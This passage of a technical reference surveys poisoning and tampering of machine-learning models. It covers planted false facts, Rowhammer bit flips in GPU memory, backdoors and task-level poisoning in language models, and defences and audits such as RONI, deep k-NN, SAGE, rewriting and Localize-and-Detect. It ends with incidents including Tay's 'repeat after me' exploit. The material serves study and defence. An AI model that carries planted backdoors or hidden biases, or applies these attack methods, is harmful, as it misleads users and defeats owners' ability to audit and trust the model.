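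Many developers have since adopted safetensors, a file format that holds numbers and a description of their layout but no program code, so opening the file can't start a hidden program. The format wouldn't have stopped PoisonGPT, because its false fact was in the numbers. Some publishers now sign and hash their model files, which lets users confirm that a file is the one the publisher released, but not that the publisher is honest.

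### How one bit can change a parameter

Even if a model's file is genuine, its parameters can change after a machine loads them into memory. Each parameter is stored as a string of bits, and a fault can turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Cosmic radiation and unstable voltage cause such flips by accident. An attacker may be able to cause them through Rowhammer, an effect in which accessing one row of memory cells very frequently disturbs the cells in neighbouring rows.

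The damage depends on which bit flips. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign $s$, five for an exponent $e$ and ten for a fraction $f$. For ordinary values, the number is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{1024}\right).$$

The exponent sets the scale of the number, and the fraction fills in the detail. To store 0.5, the machine sets $e$ to 14 and $f$ to 0. These are the results of flipping a single bit:

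| Bit that flips | Sign, exponent and fraction afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Last fraction bit | 0 01110 0000000001 | about 0.5005 |
| Sign bit | 1 01110 0000000000 | −0.5 |
| Last exponent bit | 0 01111 0000000000 | 1 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |

Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies 0.5 by 65,536. Most parameters in a neural network are small, and this bit is 0 for any number between −2 and 2, so a flip can only change it to 1. The network multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the product to many others. A product tens of thousands of times too large dominates the sum, and later layers pass the error on.

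Many deployed models store parameters as 8-bit integers instead, along with a scale that converts them into ordinary numbers. The integer lies between −128 and 127, so a single flip in it cannot produce a number like 32,768. The largest possible change is 128 steps, for example from 5 to −123. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) explain in *TFL* that attackers typically need more flips against this format. But a 128-step change to a sensitive parameter can still do great damage.

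### GPUHammer and error correction

Rowhammer was already well known on ordinary processors. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated it on a separate graphics card, the kind of hardware that runs most AI models. They produced eight bit flips on an Nvidia A6000 workstation card and used four of them against five image classifiers. The attacker's program and the classifier took turns on the same card, and the card's error correction was off.

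Two of the four bit flips hit the top exponent bit of a 16-bit parameter. They cut the five classifiers' accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, which is no better than random guessing on a test with 1,000 classes. The most accurate classifier fell from 80.3% to below 0.1%. The other two flips hit fraction bits and never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

These results are the worst of 50 attempts for each flip and classifier, with each attempt hitting a different parameter. For one of the exponent flips, however, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the accuracy on average, so the damage didn't depend on rare luck. The researchers couldn't cause this damage in models with 32-bit parameters, because none of the flips they found matched the top exponent bit in that format.

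This is a crude attack on a decision rule, because an owner would soon notice a classifier that gets everything wrong and could restore its parameters by reloading the model from an intact file. The attack is most useful as evidence that a user without special privileges can alter another user's model on shared hardware.

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data, so the hardware can repair one wrong bit in a block and detect two. All eight flips were single-bit errors, which error correction can repair, and Nvidia recommended switching it on. Error correction takes up about 6% of the A6000's memory and slowed machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10% in the researchers' tests. They found no flips on the two other cards they tried, an A100 with HBM2e memory and an RTX 3080 laptop card with GDDR6, the same type as the A6000's. Lin and colleagues explain that the sample was small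 because the memory is soldered to the card, so testing more memory means buying more cards.

In August 2026, a new attack called GPUThor defeated error correction on four Nvidia workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. The correction still detected 387 of the 389 errors it failed to repair. Tests by the researchers and Nvidia found no bit flips in GDDR6X, HBM or GDDR7 memory, but these results cover only the attacks tried so far, and the A6000 with error correction also looked safe in 2025.

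### Single flips in language models

Bit flips can change a model's behavior without breaking it completely. Guo and colleagues used fewer than 50 flips to make language models give chosen false answers to selected questions, with much less effect on other questions than earlier bit-flip attacks had.

An attacker can probably cause one chosen bit flip more easily than dozens, so the damage a single flip can do matters. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested single flips in three open language models. They used each of five existing methods for finding vulnerable bits to select 64 bits per model, then flipped the bits one at a time, restoring the model after each test. They simulated the flips in software, so the results don't show whether an attacker could produce them in real memory.

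They measured accuracy on 1,140 multiple-choice questions and also perplexity, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The undamaged models had perplexities between 8 and 14. This is how many of the 320 flips did severe damage to each model:

| Model | Perplexity rose to 1,000 or more | Accuracy fell by at least half |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 69 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 58 | 120 |
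| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 3 |

Gemma was clearly the hardest to damage. Llama's perplexity shows that many of the flips ruined it, although it looks almost as resistant as Gemma on accuracy alone. It answered 47% of the questions correctly before any flip, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so it would lose slightly less than half its accuracy even if a flip reduced it to guessing.

The choice of bit mattered as much as the choice of model. On Mistral, 62 of the 64 bits selected by one method cut accuracy by at least half when flipped, compared with only one of the 64 selected by another. Studies that report only the most harmful bit therefore provide little evidence of how many dangerous bits a model has.

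Some bit flips biased the model's answers without much loss of accuracy. For at least 14 of the 64 bits that one method found in Llama, accuracy fell by less than 10% of its original value, yet the model gave the same answer to more than half of the questions, usually "A". An owner who tracked only accuracy could miss this bias, but counting how often each answer appears would reveal it.

The weak points also carried over to other models. Developers often build vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on top of an open language model. Wang and colleagues flipped bits at the same positions in nine such models without searching again. In those based on Llama, all 64 bits from the most damaging method cut accuracy by at least half. An attacker could therefore study a public model and use the results to attack a product built on it, if they could flip the right bit.

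### Rotated Robustness

A single bit can do so much harm partly because a few of the values passing through a language model are much larger than the rest. If a fault changes a parameter by $\Delta w$, and the model multiplies that parameter by a value $x$, the immediate error is $x\,\Delta w$. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) traced several catastrophic faults in one small model to parameters that all multiplied the same internal value. That value reached about 6, while the values around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The immediate error was therefore about 30 times as large as the same fault would have caused in a parameter multiplied by 0.2.

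Their defence spreads the large values out. If $X$ holds the values entering a layer and $W$ holds its parameters, the layer computes $XW$. For any rotation matrix $Q$, which satisfies $QQ^\top = I$,

$$XW = (XQ)(Q^\top W).$$

The owner stores $Q^\top W$ instead of $W$, and the model multiplies its values by the rotation $Q$ as it runs. The output stays the same except for rounding. In two dimensions, one rotation turns the pair $(a, 0)$ into $(a/\sqrt{2}, a/\sqrt{2})$. When a single large value is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, each receives 1/64 of its original size. Each stored parameter then multiplies only a fraction of the large value, so a fault in any one parameter does less harm. The method mixes the largest values most thoroughly, and it needs no retraining.

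Liu and Chen tested eight models with up to 14 billion parameters, stored as 8-bit integers. They flipped up to 100 bits in each model, choosing the most damaging bit each time, and counted a perplexity above 100 as failure. The unprotected models all failed within 2 to 18 flips. With the defence, six of the eight withstood all 100 flips, and the other two failed after 79 and 99. Liu and Chen ran a new search on the protected models instead of reusing the bits found in the unprotected ones, which makes this a fairly demanding test.

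Random bit flips were much less dangerous than a handful of chosen ones. When the researchers flipped about 15.7 million random bits in an unprotected model with 7 billion parameters, it failed in 3.4% of 1,000 trials. With the defence, none of the four models in this test failed. Chosen label errors also harm classifiers more than random ones do, but the difference is less extreme.

Much of the benefit seems to come from rotation in general. QuaRot, a rotation method that other researchers designed for compressing models, kept five of the eight models working through all 100 flips. The new method did better on the three smallest models. It also slowed prompt processing less, by 5% to 14% compared with 14% to 68% for QuaRot. It slowed token generation by 0.5% to 10% and increased storage by less than 0.6%.

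Rotation is mathematically guaranteed only to preserve the layer's output and spread out individual values. Its resistance to attack is an experimental finding. Liu and Chen also assumed that faults affect only the integers in the model's main layers, and not the scales, the word embeddings, the normalisation parameters or the defence's own data. A fault in a scale can change a whole group of parameters at once. The failure threshold detects a model that can no longer predict text, but not one that has learned a single false answer. Because rotation preserves the rule a model already has, it would also preserve PoisonGPT's false claim about Gagarin.

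## Tests of detection methods

An owner who suspects poisoning can examine the training data or the finished model. Filters on training data tend to do well against the attacks their designers planned for, but worse when other people test them. Auditing a finished model doesn't require the data, but the auditor has to find an unwanted behaviour without knowing what it is.

### Rejecting examples that cause errors

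The most direct kind of filter measures how much harm each training example does. In their 2008 work on SpamBayes, Nelson and colleagues called this Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. To test an email, they trained a spam filter on 20 other emails and counted its mistakes on another 50. Then they added the email to the 20, trained again and counted again. They did this with five random samples and rejected the email if it caused significantly more mistakes on average.

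A test of RONI used 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of an attack that makes the filter block legitimate mail in general. RONI caught every attack email and flagged none of the ordinary spam. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple threshold separated the two.

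RONI failed against the focused attack, which blocks one email that the victim has yet to receive. That email isn't among the 50 test messages, so RONI misses the damage. A later version, tRONI, also checks for errors on the target. But as *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out, the defender then has to know which inputs the attacker is targeting.

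The toy filter from the start of this reference shows why the samples are so small. The attacker's false item caused no errors on the 18 honest items, so a test that used the whole training set would have accepted it. If the sample instead had only three legitimate items, averaging 2, and the malicious average were still 8, the false item would raise the legitimate average to 7 and the boundary to 7.5, and malicious items that score 7 and 7.25 would get through. A bad example is easier to detect in a small sample, but the owner has to retrain the model many times to judge every example. This takes little computation for a spam filter but a great deal for a large neural network. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) criticises RONI as inefficient, and warns more generally that poisoned data may have no effect on test performance at all.

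RONI also needs test data that the attacker hasn't touched. In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) explain that this requirement is reasonable if the owner started with a clean data set and added to it later. In what they call the embedded scenario, the poison may have been there from the beginning, and the owner has no time stamps or records of origin to identify a safe subset. This is probably true of much data from the web.

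### Comparing an example with its neighbours

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared each training image's label with the labels of its $k$ nearest neighbours, the training images whose neural network features are closest to its own. They removed the image before training if its label wasn't the most common one among these neighbours.

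A nearest-neighbour vote is well suited to detecting clean-label poisoning. In the dog-and-fish experiment, the poison image's nearest neighbours would be mostly fish, so its label, "dog", would lose the vote.

If $k$ is too small, several poison images near the same target could outvote the other images around them. With 50 poison images, each has at most 49 others among its neighbours. If $k$ is 101, at least 52 neighbours are not poison, and they form a majority if they belong to the target's class. The owner doesn't know how many poison images there are, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to between one and two times the number of images in a class. A much larger $k$ includes images from other classes and makes the method discard clean data.

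In the first tests, Peri and colleagues used only sets of poison images that had succeeded without a defence. None succeeded after filtering with deep k-NN. Against the Poison Frogs method, deep k-NN removed 799 of 800 poison images and 0.6% of the clean ones. A simpler filter, which removes the images furthest from the average of their class, caught only 395 of the 800. Against Convex Polytope, deep k-NN removed all 510 poison images and 4.3% of the clean ones.

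The method depends on the labels being mostly right and on features that form a separate cluster for each class. Peri and colleagues got their features from networks they had trained on clean data, and an owner whose whole data set is suspect has no such network. The method also did worse when the target's class had far fewer images than the others, because there were too few clean neighbours to outvote the poisoned ones. Peri and colleagues fixed this by copying images in the small class until the classes were equal in size.

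### A retest in 2026

In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) retested deep k-NN alongside other filters, including their own and EPIC. EPIC drops training examples whose effect on the model's parameters is unlike that of any other example. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), which introduced it, EPIC cut the success rate of Witches' Brew from 45% to 1% but lowered accuracy by almost 5 percentage points.

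Han and colleagues designed SAGE for an owner who has had experts verify a few training images. In the main tests there were 22: two clean images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and two confirmed poison images. For every other image, SAGE computes

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j} g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}},$$

where $s_j$ is the similarity between that image and verified image $j$, $g_j$ is 1 for a poison image and 0 for a clean one, and $\tau$ controls how much the most similar images dominate. SAGE removes the image if the result is 0.5 or more. An image equally similar to all 22 would score only 2/22, or 9%, so it has to resemble the two known poisons much more closely than the clean images.

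The table gives average results on CIFAR-10 at the middle of three limits on how much the attacker could alter each image. Each training set had 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned.

| Attack, with its success rate before filtering | Filter | Poison images found | All images removed | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs method, 25% | Deep k-NN | 85 | 273 | 10% |
| | EPIC | 454 | 9,190 | 0% |
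| | SAGE | 497 | 769 | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope, 100% | Deep k-NN | 176 | 363 | 0% |
| | EPIC | 481 | 9,237 | 15% |
| | SAGE | 496 | 832 | 0% |
| Witches' Brew, 95% | Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% |
| | EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% |
| | SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% |

Deep k-NN found far fewer poison images than it had in 2019. The average number found ranged from 19 to 219 out of 500 across all the CIFAR-10 settings, yet the attacks usually failed afterwards. Similarly, Han and colleagues reported that SAGE found only half the poison images on TinyImageNet but cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. They suggest that an attack works only if a large enough share of its poison images remains in the training data.

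This explanation is less convincing for Witches' Brew. EPIC discarded 40% of the training set but found only 60 of the poison images, whereas discarding 40% at random would have removed about 200. Deep k-NN removed just 225 of the 50,000 training images, which could hardly explain why the network's accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 94.9% without a filter. The filtered and unfiltered networks probably also differed in some other way, which may account for some of the fall in attack success. The number of poison images found is therefore a safer measure than attack success, and SAGE found many more than the other methods.

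But SAGE starts with two confirmed examples of the attack it is meant to detect. Investigators may have such examples after an incident, but they are less likely to have them for a routine check. The clean examples also have to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose them at random instead, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 in the same test with balanced examples.

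Verifying even a few images is hard. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had correct labels and small changes. Such mistakes can ruin filters that rely on a larger trusted set. One such filter performed worse than random selection when just one of 100 supposedly clean images was poisoned.

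### Filtering text

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on a fine-tuning set with 5,040 benign mathematics examples and 100 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were relevant and well written, and contained nothing harmful. Some filters flagged statistical outliers, and another used a language model to rate the quality of each example. Most configurations detected none of the poisoned examples.

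The best filter had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags, and a perfect filter scores 1. A filter would score about the same if it flagged 38 of 100 poisoned examples, left the other 62 in the training set, and wrongly flagged 62 clean examples.

### Rewriting the training text

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, use a second language model to rewrite every training example before fine-tuning, so they don't have to find the poisoned ones. For each example, their program searches a trusted collection for the most similar benign examples. It gives these to the rewriting model, along with the original and an instruction to make the text safe. The owner then fine-tunes on the rewritten text alone.

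In tests with five kinds of backdoor and four models, rewriting cut the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. Without the benign examples, the rate was 40.2%. Halloran and Bhatt also tested poisoning without a trigger, by recreating the experiment in which Bowen and colleagues taught models to comply with harmful requests, with 2% of the examples harmful. These are the models' scores on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests on which a higher score means more compliance:

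| Model | Before fine-tuning | Poisoned, no defence | Rewritten without benign examples | Rewritten with benign examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.7% | 57.2% | 54.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.2% | 70.9% | 64.4% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% | 76.2% | 71.5% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 72.0% | 49.2% | 33.4% |

On average, the full method prevented about two-thirds of the increase. Most of this reduction came from the benign examples. Having the second model only paraphrase the text helped little, and the four models still averaged 62%. The protection also varied by model: the smaller Qwen model ended close to its starting value, while Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2.1% to 33.4%.

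The method adds little time. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, it increased the total time for rewriting, training and answering the test prompts from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. It also doesn't seem to make the training data less useful. When Halloran and Bhatt rewrote a clean data set and fine-tuned on the result, the models' average scores on seven standard benchmarks stayed the same or rose by up to 2.4 percentage points.

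Halloran and Bhatt prove, within their mathematical model of rewriting, that supplying benign examples makes a benign result more likely. Their proof doesn't guarantee that a prediction will stay the same despite a given number of poisoned examples, as the certificates for partition-and-vote training do. Their experiments also used openly harmful text, which a rewriting model may recognise. A year or an animal in a poem, as in PoisonForge, isn't unsafe, so an instruction to make the text safe doesn't call for removing it.

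In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that 11 data-level defences were unreliable against one covert kind of poisoning, but that audits of the trained model sometimes detected it.

### Auditing a model's behaviour

Data filters cannot detect tampering if the owner downloaded a finished model or if someone altered its parameters directly. Memory error checks can catch some faults in the parameters, but the owner has to test the model to find out what it has learned.

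In an automated behavioural audit, one language model sends questions to the suspect model over several turns, and another checks the conversations for signs of tampering. Draganov and colleagues ran such audits with the Petri framework. They also asked models directly about their preferences. For models with public parameters, they had the model complete a sentence about loyalty and a second model judge the result.

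Such audits don't require training data or a theory of how the model was poisoned, but they have to ask about the affected subject. If a model misbehaves on a subject that comes up in one audit conversation in 200, an audit of 100 conversations would miss it 61% of the time. Even on the right subject, an auditor would need hundreds of answers to notice a bias as small as the one in the printer example, and would also have to know how often a clean model recommends each brand. Comparing the model with a clean version would help show which subjects to examine and what answers to expect.

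### Searching for a trigger that does not exist

Much research on auditing concerns backdoors, where the auditor can look for the trigger. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors to test methods of finding triggers. Their simplest method takes a list of about 24,000 possible triggers, adds each one to some 150 prompts, and ranks them by how often the unwanted behaviour appears. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put it on the list and inserted each possible trigger at the position used in training. Three methods that build a trigger step by step, without a list, never recovered the real one. They mostly produced strings that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues concluded that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

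All these searches look for text that triggers the behaviour. The auditor compares a model's answers with and without a candidate string, and a large difference suggests a backdoor. Task-level poisoning has no such string. A model that puts an animal into every poem does so with or without the candidate, and no candidate will make it put one into a translation. One of the ToxScreen attacks is a borderline case: it makes a model hostile whenever a prompt concerns a certain public figure. An auditor might find this attack by trying a list of names, but only after deciding to look for hostility towards people.

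In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, who had all worked on PoisonForge, tested a published trigger scanner on 18 models with task-level poisoning. The scanner gets a model to produce text it may have memorised from training, then tests recurring strings from that text as possible triggers. It flagged none of the 18 models. Their median suspicion score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 for eight clean models. As a check, the researchers also ran the scanner on four models with real triggers, and it detected two, with scores of 0.86 and 1.

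Fragments of the planted content appeared in the text the scanner extracted from all 18 models, and for seven of them the content itself was among the ten leading candidates. But the scanner tests whether adding a string to a prompt causes the behaviour, and these strings were the behaviour itself rather than a trigger for it.

### Localize-and-Detect

The three researchers therefore designed an audit that looks for an affected task and planted content. The auditor needs query access to the fine-tuned model and the base model it was fine-tuned from, as well as a list of tasks on which the model might misbehave. Sun and colleagues used 141 tasks, such as writing a verse or summarising a dialogue, with up to 30 prompts for each.

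#### Finding the task

The first step is to look for the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. For each prompt, the base model generates up to 64 tokens of an answer. The program then gives this text to both the base model and the fine-tuned model and records the probabilities they assign to every next token at each position. Since both models receive the same text, any difference in these probabilities comes from fine-tuning.

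If $p$ is the fine-tuned model's set of probabilities at one position and $q$ is the base model's, the program measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{m(v)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{m(v)}, \quad m(v) = \frac{p(v)+q(v)}{2}.$$

The sums run over all possible tokens $v$, and $m$ is the average of the two models' probabilities. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if the models give identical probabilities and 1 if no token is possible under both. For example, suppose there are only two possible tokens. The base model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the fine-tuned model gives each 50%. The averages are 70% and 30%, and the divergence is about 0.15.

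The score for a task $r$ is the average divergence over all positions and prompts:

$$S(r) = \frac{1}{|P_r|}\sum_{x \in P_r}\frac{1}{T_x}\sum_{t=1}^{T_x} D(p_t, q_t).$$

Here $P_r$ is the set of prompts for the task and $T_x$ is the number of positions scored for prompt $x$. The program ranks the 141 tasks by this score and keeps the top three.

Honest fine-tuning also changes a model, so a high score isn't evidence of poisoning. In the main tests, the poisoned task ranked first for only 12 of 108 poisoned models, but in the top three for 73. In most of the others, honest training had changed the model more on other tasks than the poison had on the target.

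#### Finding the content

The second step samples 90 answers from each model for each of the three tasks. The audit reports poisoning and names the task if any string of one to six words appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's. The string must also contain a meaningful word that is absent from the prompt. In one test, the word "Guatemala" appeared in 87% of the verses from a model with a planted country and in none of the base model's.

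The comparison with the base model prevents most false alarms. When the researchers supplied the correct task and left the comparison out, the second step detected 107 of the 108 poisoned models, but it also raised an alarm on at least one task for 28 of 30 clean models. Shortlisting tasks also helps prevent false alarms. When the second step ran on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because a harmless phrase has more chances to recur across more tasks. It also traced only 16 of the 108 poisoned models to the right task, because other tasks often scored higher.

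#### Results

The researchers fine-tuned 108 versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 benign examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They varied the target task, the kind of content and how it appeared. The full audit identified the correct task for 56 models, identified an incorrect task for one, and classified the other 51 as clean.

Many of the attacks the audit missed were weak. Sun and colleagues called an attack successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of the model's answers on the target task, the same threshold the audit uses. The audit found the right task for 45 of the 53 successful attacks and for 11 of the 55 weaker ones. The audit did badly on long narratives, but only three of the 36 attacks on that task were successful. Missing a weak attack can still matter, because planted content in 40% of answers could reach many users.

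Some strong attacks also went undetected. One model mentioned birds in 92% of its verses, but the base model also wrote about birds, so the word didn't count as new. Content that varies between answers is also hard to detect. Another model mentioned different Central American countries, and the most frequent, Costa Rica, appeared in only 52% of its answers. With the correct task supplied, the second step detected this model through the word "shiny", a side effect of the poisoned examples that appeared in 74% of the answers.

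Results were similar on a second model family, where the audit traced 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen2.5-7B models to the right task. The audit also worked on models whose developers would train all the parameters rather than a small added set, finding the task for 15 of 16 successful attacks with planted names.

The audit was less robust to changes in the prompts and in the benign training data. With reworded instructions, the number of correct reports for the Llama models fell from 55 to 34, partly because the attacks became weaker. In another test, the researchers retrained 12 of the poisoned models on 40 or 100 benign tasks instead of 20. The audit then found the right task for at most two of the 12, compared with eight before. The additional benign training had changed the models on more tasks, and some of these ranked above the target, which fell out of the top three. Keeping ten tasks instead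 of three restored the result to eight, but required 3.3 times as much text generation. A commercial developer may well fine-tune on hundreds of tasks, so the right length for the shortlist could differ a lot between models.

#### What the auditor must have

The audit requires the base model, which its publisher may have withdrawn or a product's vendor may not reveal. The auditor doesn't need the parameters of either model, however. The probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position were enough for the first step, and many commercial services provide similar data. Access to the models' internal activity gave better results than the token probabilities only when the auditor also had clean models fine-tuned on the same tasks.

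The audit also requires a base model that has not been poisoned. It detects changes made by fine-tuning, so if an attacker had poisoned the base model during pre-training, the base and fine-tuned models would show the same bias and comparing them would not reveal it.

Finally, the target task has to be on the auditor's list. When Sun and colleagues took it off, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It flagged the other eight because their planted content had spread to tasks that were still on the list. In those cases it identified the wrong task but recovered all or part of the planted content. An auditor can make the list longer, but an outsider may find it hard to guess which tasks a specialised model was trained on.

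### How many alarms would be correct

The audit flagged one of 30 clean models. That model had learned to write "make sure" in its dialogue summaries, a phrase the base model hadn't used. The importance of this false alarm rate depends on how rare poisoning is.

Suppose that attackers have poisoned 1% of all fine-tuned models, and that somebody audits 10,000 of them. If the audit finds the right task for 56 in every 108 poisoned models, it will correctly identify about 52 of the 100. If it flags one clean model in 30, it will also raise an alarm for about 330 of the 9,900 clean ones. The share of alarms that are correct is then

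$$\frac{0.01 \times \frac{56}{108}}{0.01 \times \frac{56}{108} + 0.99 \times \frac{1}{30}} \approx 0.14,$$

or about one in seven. If all the attacks were strong enough to count as successful, the audit would find 45 in 53 of them, and about one alarm in five would be correct. If attackers had poisoned 10% of models instead of 1%, the original rates would make nearly two alarms in three correct.

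A test on 30 clean models can't measure the false-alarm rate precisely. One alarm in 30 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 17%. If 1% of models were poisoned, 86% of alarms would be correct at the low end of that range and 3% at the high end. Sun and colleagues tested 48 more clean models, each fine-tuned on a different task. Over three runs, the audit flagged an average of 2.8% of them, which suggests that one in 30 is roughly right for models of this kind.

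At the same rates, a model that passes the audit still has about a 0.5% chance of being poisoned, down from 1% before the audit. About 48 of the 100 poisoned models would pass, along with 9,570 clean ones.

Repeating the audit wouldn't remove many of the false alarms, because they are not random. All three runs flagged the same one of the 30 clean models, each time because fine-tuning had taught it a new phrase. Having someone read the audit's findings is more useful. Reading the evidence for 382 flagged models is much less work than investigating 10,000, and most people would dismiss "make sure" at once. They might dismiss "shiny" just as quickly, although the audit's list of suspicious strings for that model also included "costa rica".

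## Incidents, field measurements and surveys

The 1% figure in that calculation was an assumption, because nobody has measured how often attackers poison models. Public evidence from outside the laboratory consists of a few incidents, some tests of what chatbots repeat, and surveys of people who build or protect AI systems.

To confirm a case of decision rule poisoning, investigators would have to show that somebody tampered on purpose, that the tampering changed a trained model, and that the model then gave wrong answers on clean inputs. In each of the best-known cases, the evidence for at least one of these points is missing or disputed.

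| Case | Who documented it | Change in a trained model | Intent | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Microsoft and outside observers | Disputed | Clear | Offensive posts; Microsoft withdrew the chatbot |
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Google | Not stated | Clear, according to Google | None stated |
| Malware samples, 2020 | McAfee | Not stated | Unknown | None stated |
| ByteDance, 2024 | ByteDance | Disrupted training, but no known corrupted model | Alleged in a lawsuit | Amount undisclosed |
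| Pravda network, 2024–25 | NewsGuard and academic researchers | Not shown | Likely but unproven | False claims in some chatbot answers, cause disputed |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | The organisers and the press | Not shown | Openly declared | None reported |

### False reports to Gmail

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from its users. *The War Against Spam*, an early account from inside Google by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" help set a reputation score for each sender. The clicks also provide examples from which the system learns new rules.

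Spammers can try to shift a spam filter's decision boundary by reporting their own messages as legitimate. Bursztein wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly did this on a massive scale. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

Bursztein's account is first-hand, and mass false reports in a spammer's favour have few innocent explanations. But he calls them attempts, and does not say whether they changed the filter or let more spam through. Google could probably have found out, since Bursztein recommends running each new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic and comparing the results.

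Taylor and colleagues mention that many users hardly ever look in their spam folder, so few honest "Not Spam" reports compete with the false ones, which may have helped the spammers.

A similar case from 2020 involved a platform where security firms share malware samples. According to PromptRiskDB, which reproduces records from the research organisation MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had submitted many altered copies of a single file within a short time. Some of the copies could not run but still received the ransomware label. An antivirus model trained on them might learn to treat harmless features as signs of ransomware. The record lists no model that did, and no culprit or motive.

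### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. Within hours it was posting that Hitler was right, and Microsoft took it offline. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the company blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. Posts on the message board 4chan, in which users encouraged one another and shared instructions, support the claim that the attack was deliberate.

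Tay, now the standard example of data poisoning, may not have learned anything from the abuse. According to the MITRE record, again as PromptRiskDB reproduces it, Tay used its conversations as training data, the abuse skewed that data, and Tay's algorithms began learning to produce offensive material. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) likewise describes a system designed to take in text from its users.

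In Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blogger reconstructed the day from tweets and 4chan threads and came to a different view. The blogger found that almost six hours of trolling had little effect. Then a user discovered that Tay would obey the command "repeat after me", and others used it to dictate offensive posts. The blogger first wrote that Tay had absorbed the dictated text and reused it later, but withdrew this claim after finding no evidence for it.

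If attackers dictated the worst posts, Tay's decision rule may not have changed at all. Supplying the words at the time of use is closer to an attack on the input than to poisoning. But in at least one case, Tay produced an offensive comparison with Hitler without being given the command. The blogger thought it looked like ordinary clumsy text generation from a large body of writing, which Tay could have done from the start.

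The blogger had no access to Tay's code. Microsoft could have settled whether Tay was poisoned by asking the launch and shutdown versions the same neutral questions. Without that comparison, Tay is a documented case of deliberate abuse and embarrassing output, but only a possible case of poisoning.

### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and confirmed the dismissal in October, after rumours had spread online. According to Futurism, the company said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. ByteDance denied that the interference had affected its commercial projects, online business or large language models.

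Rumours described losses of tens of millions of dollars and the involvement of 8,000 graphics processors. ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated", Fortune (2024) reported. The company did not disclose the actual loss, according to Yicai Global's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*.

In November ByteDance sued the former intern in Beijing for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million, and a public apology. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company alleged the intern had tampered with the project in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated. Mo and Goh (2024) reported that the intern did not immediately respond to their emails. The sum is the company's claim rather than an independent measurement of its loss, and none of these reports includes a court's finding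 on the facts or the motive.

The ByteDance intern case is fairly good evidence that an insider can interfere with training, but poor evidence of a poisoned model. Someone who makes training fail wastes time and computing power, whereas a poisoner needs training to finish and produce a model that people will use. No public account describes a finished ByteDance model that gave wrong answers because of the intern.

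### The Pravda network

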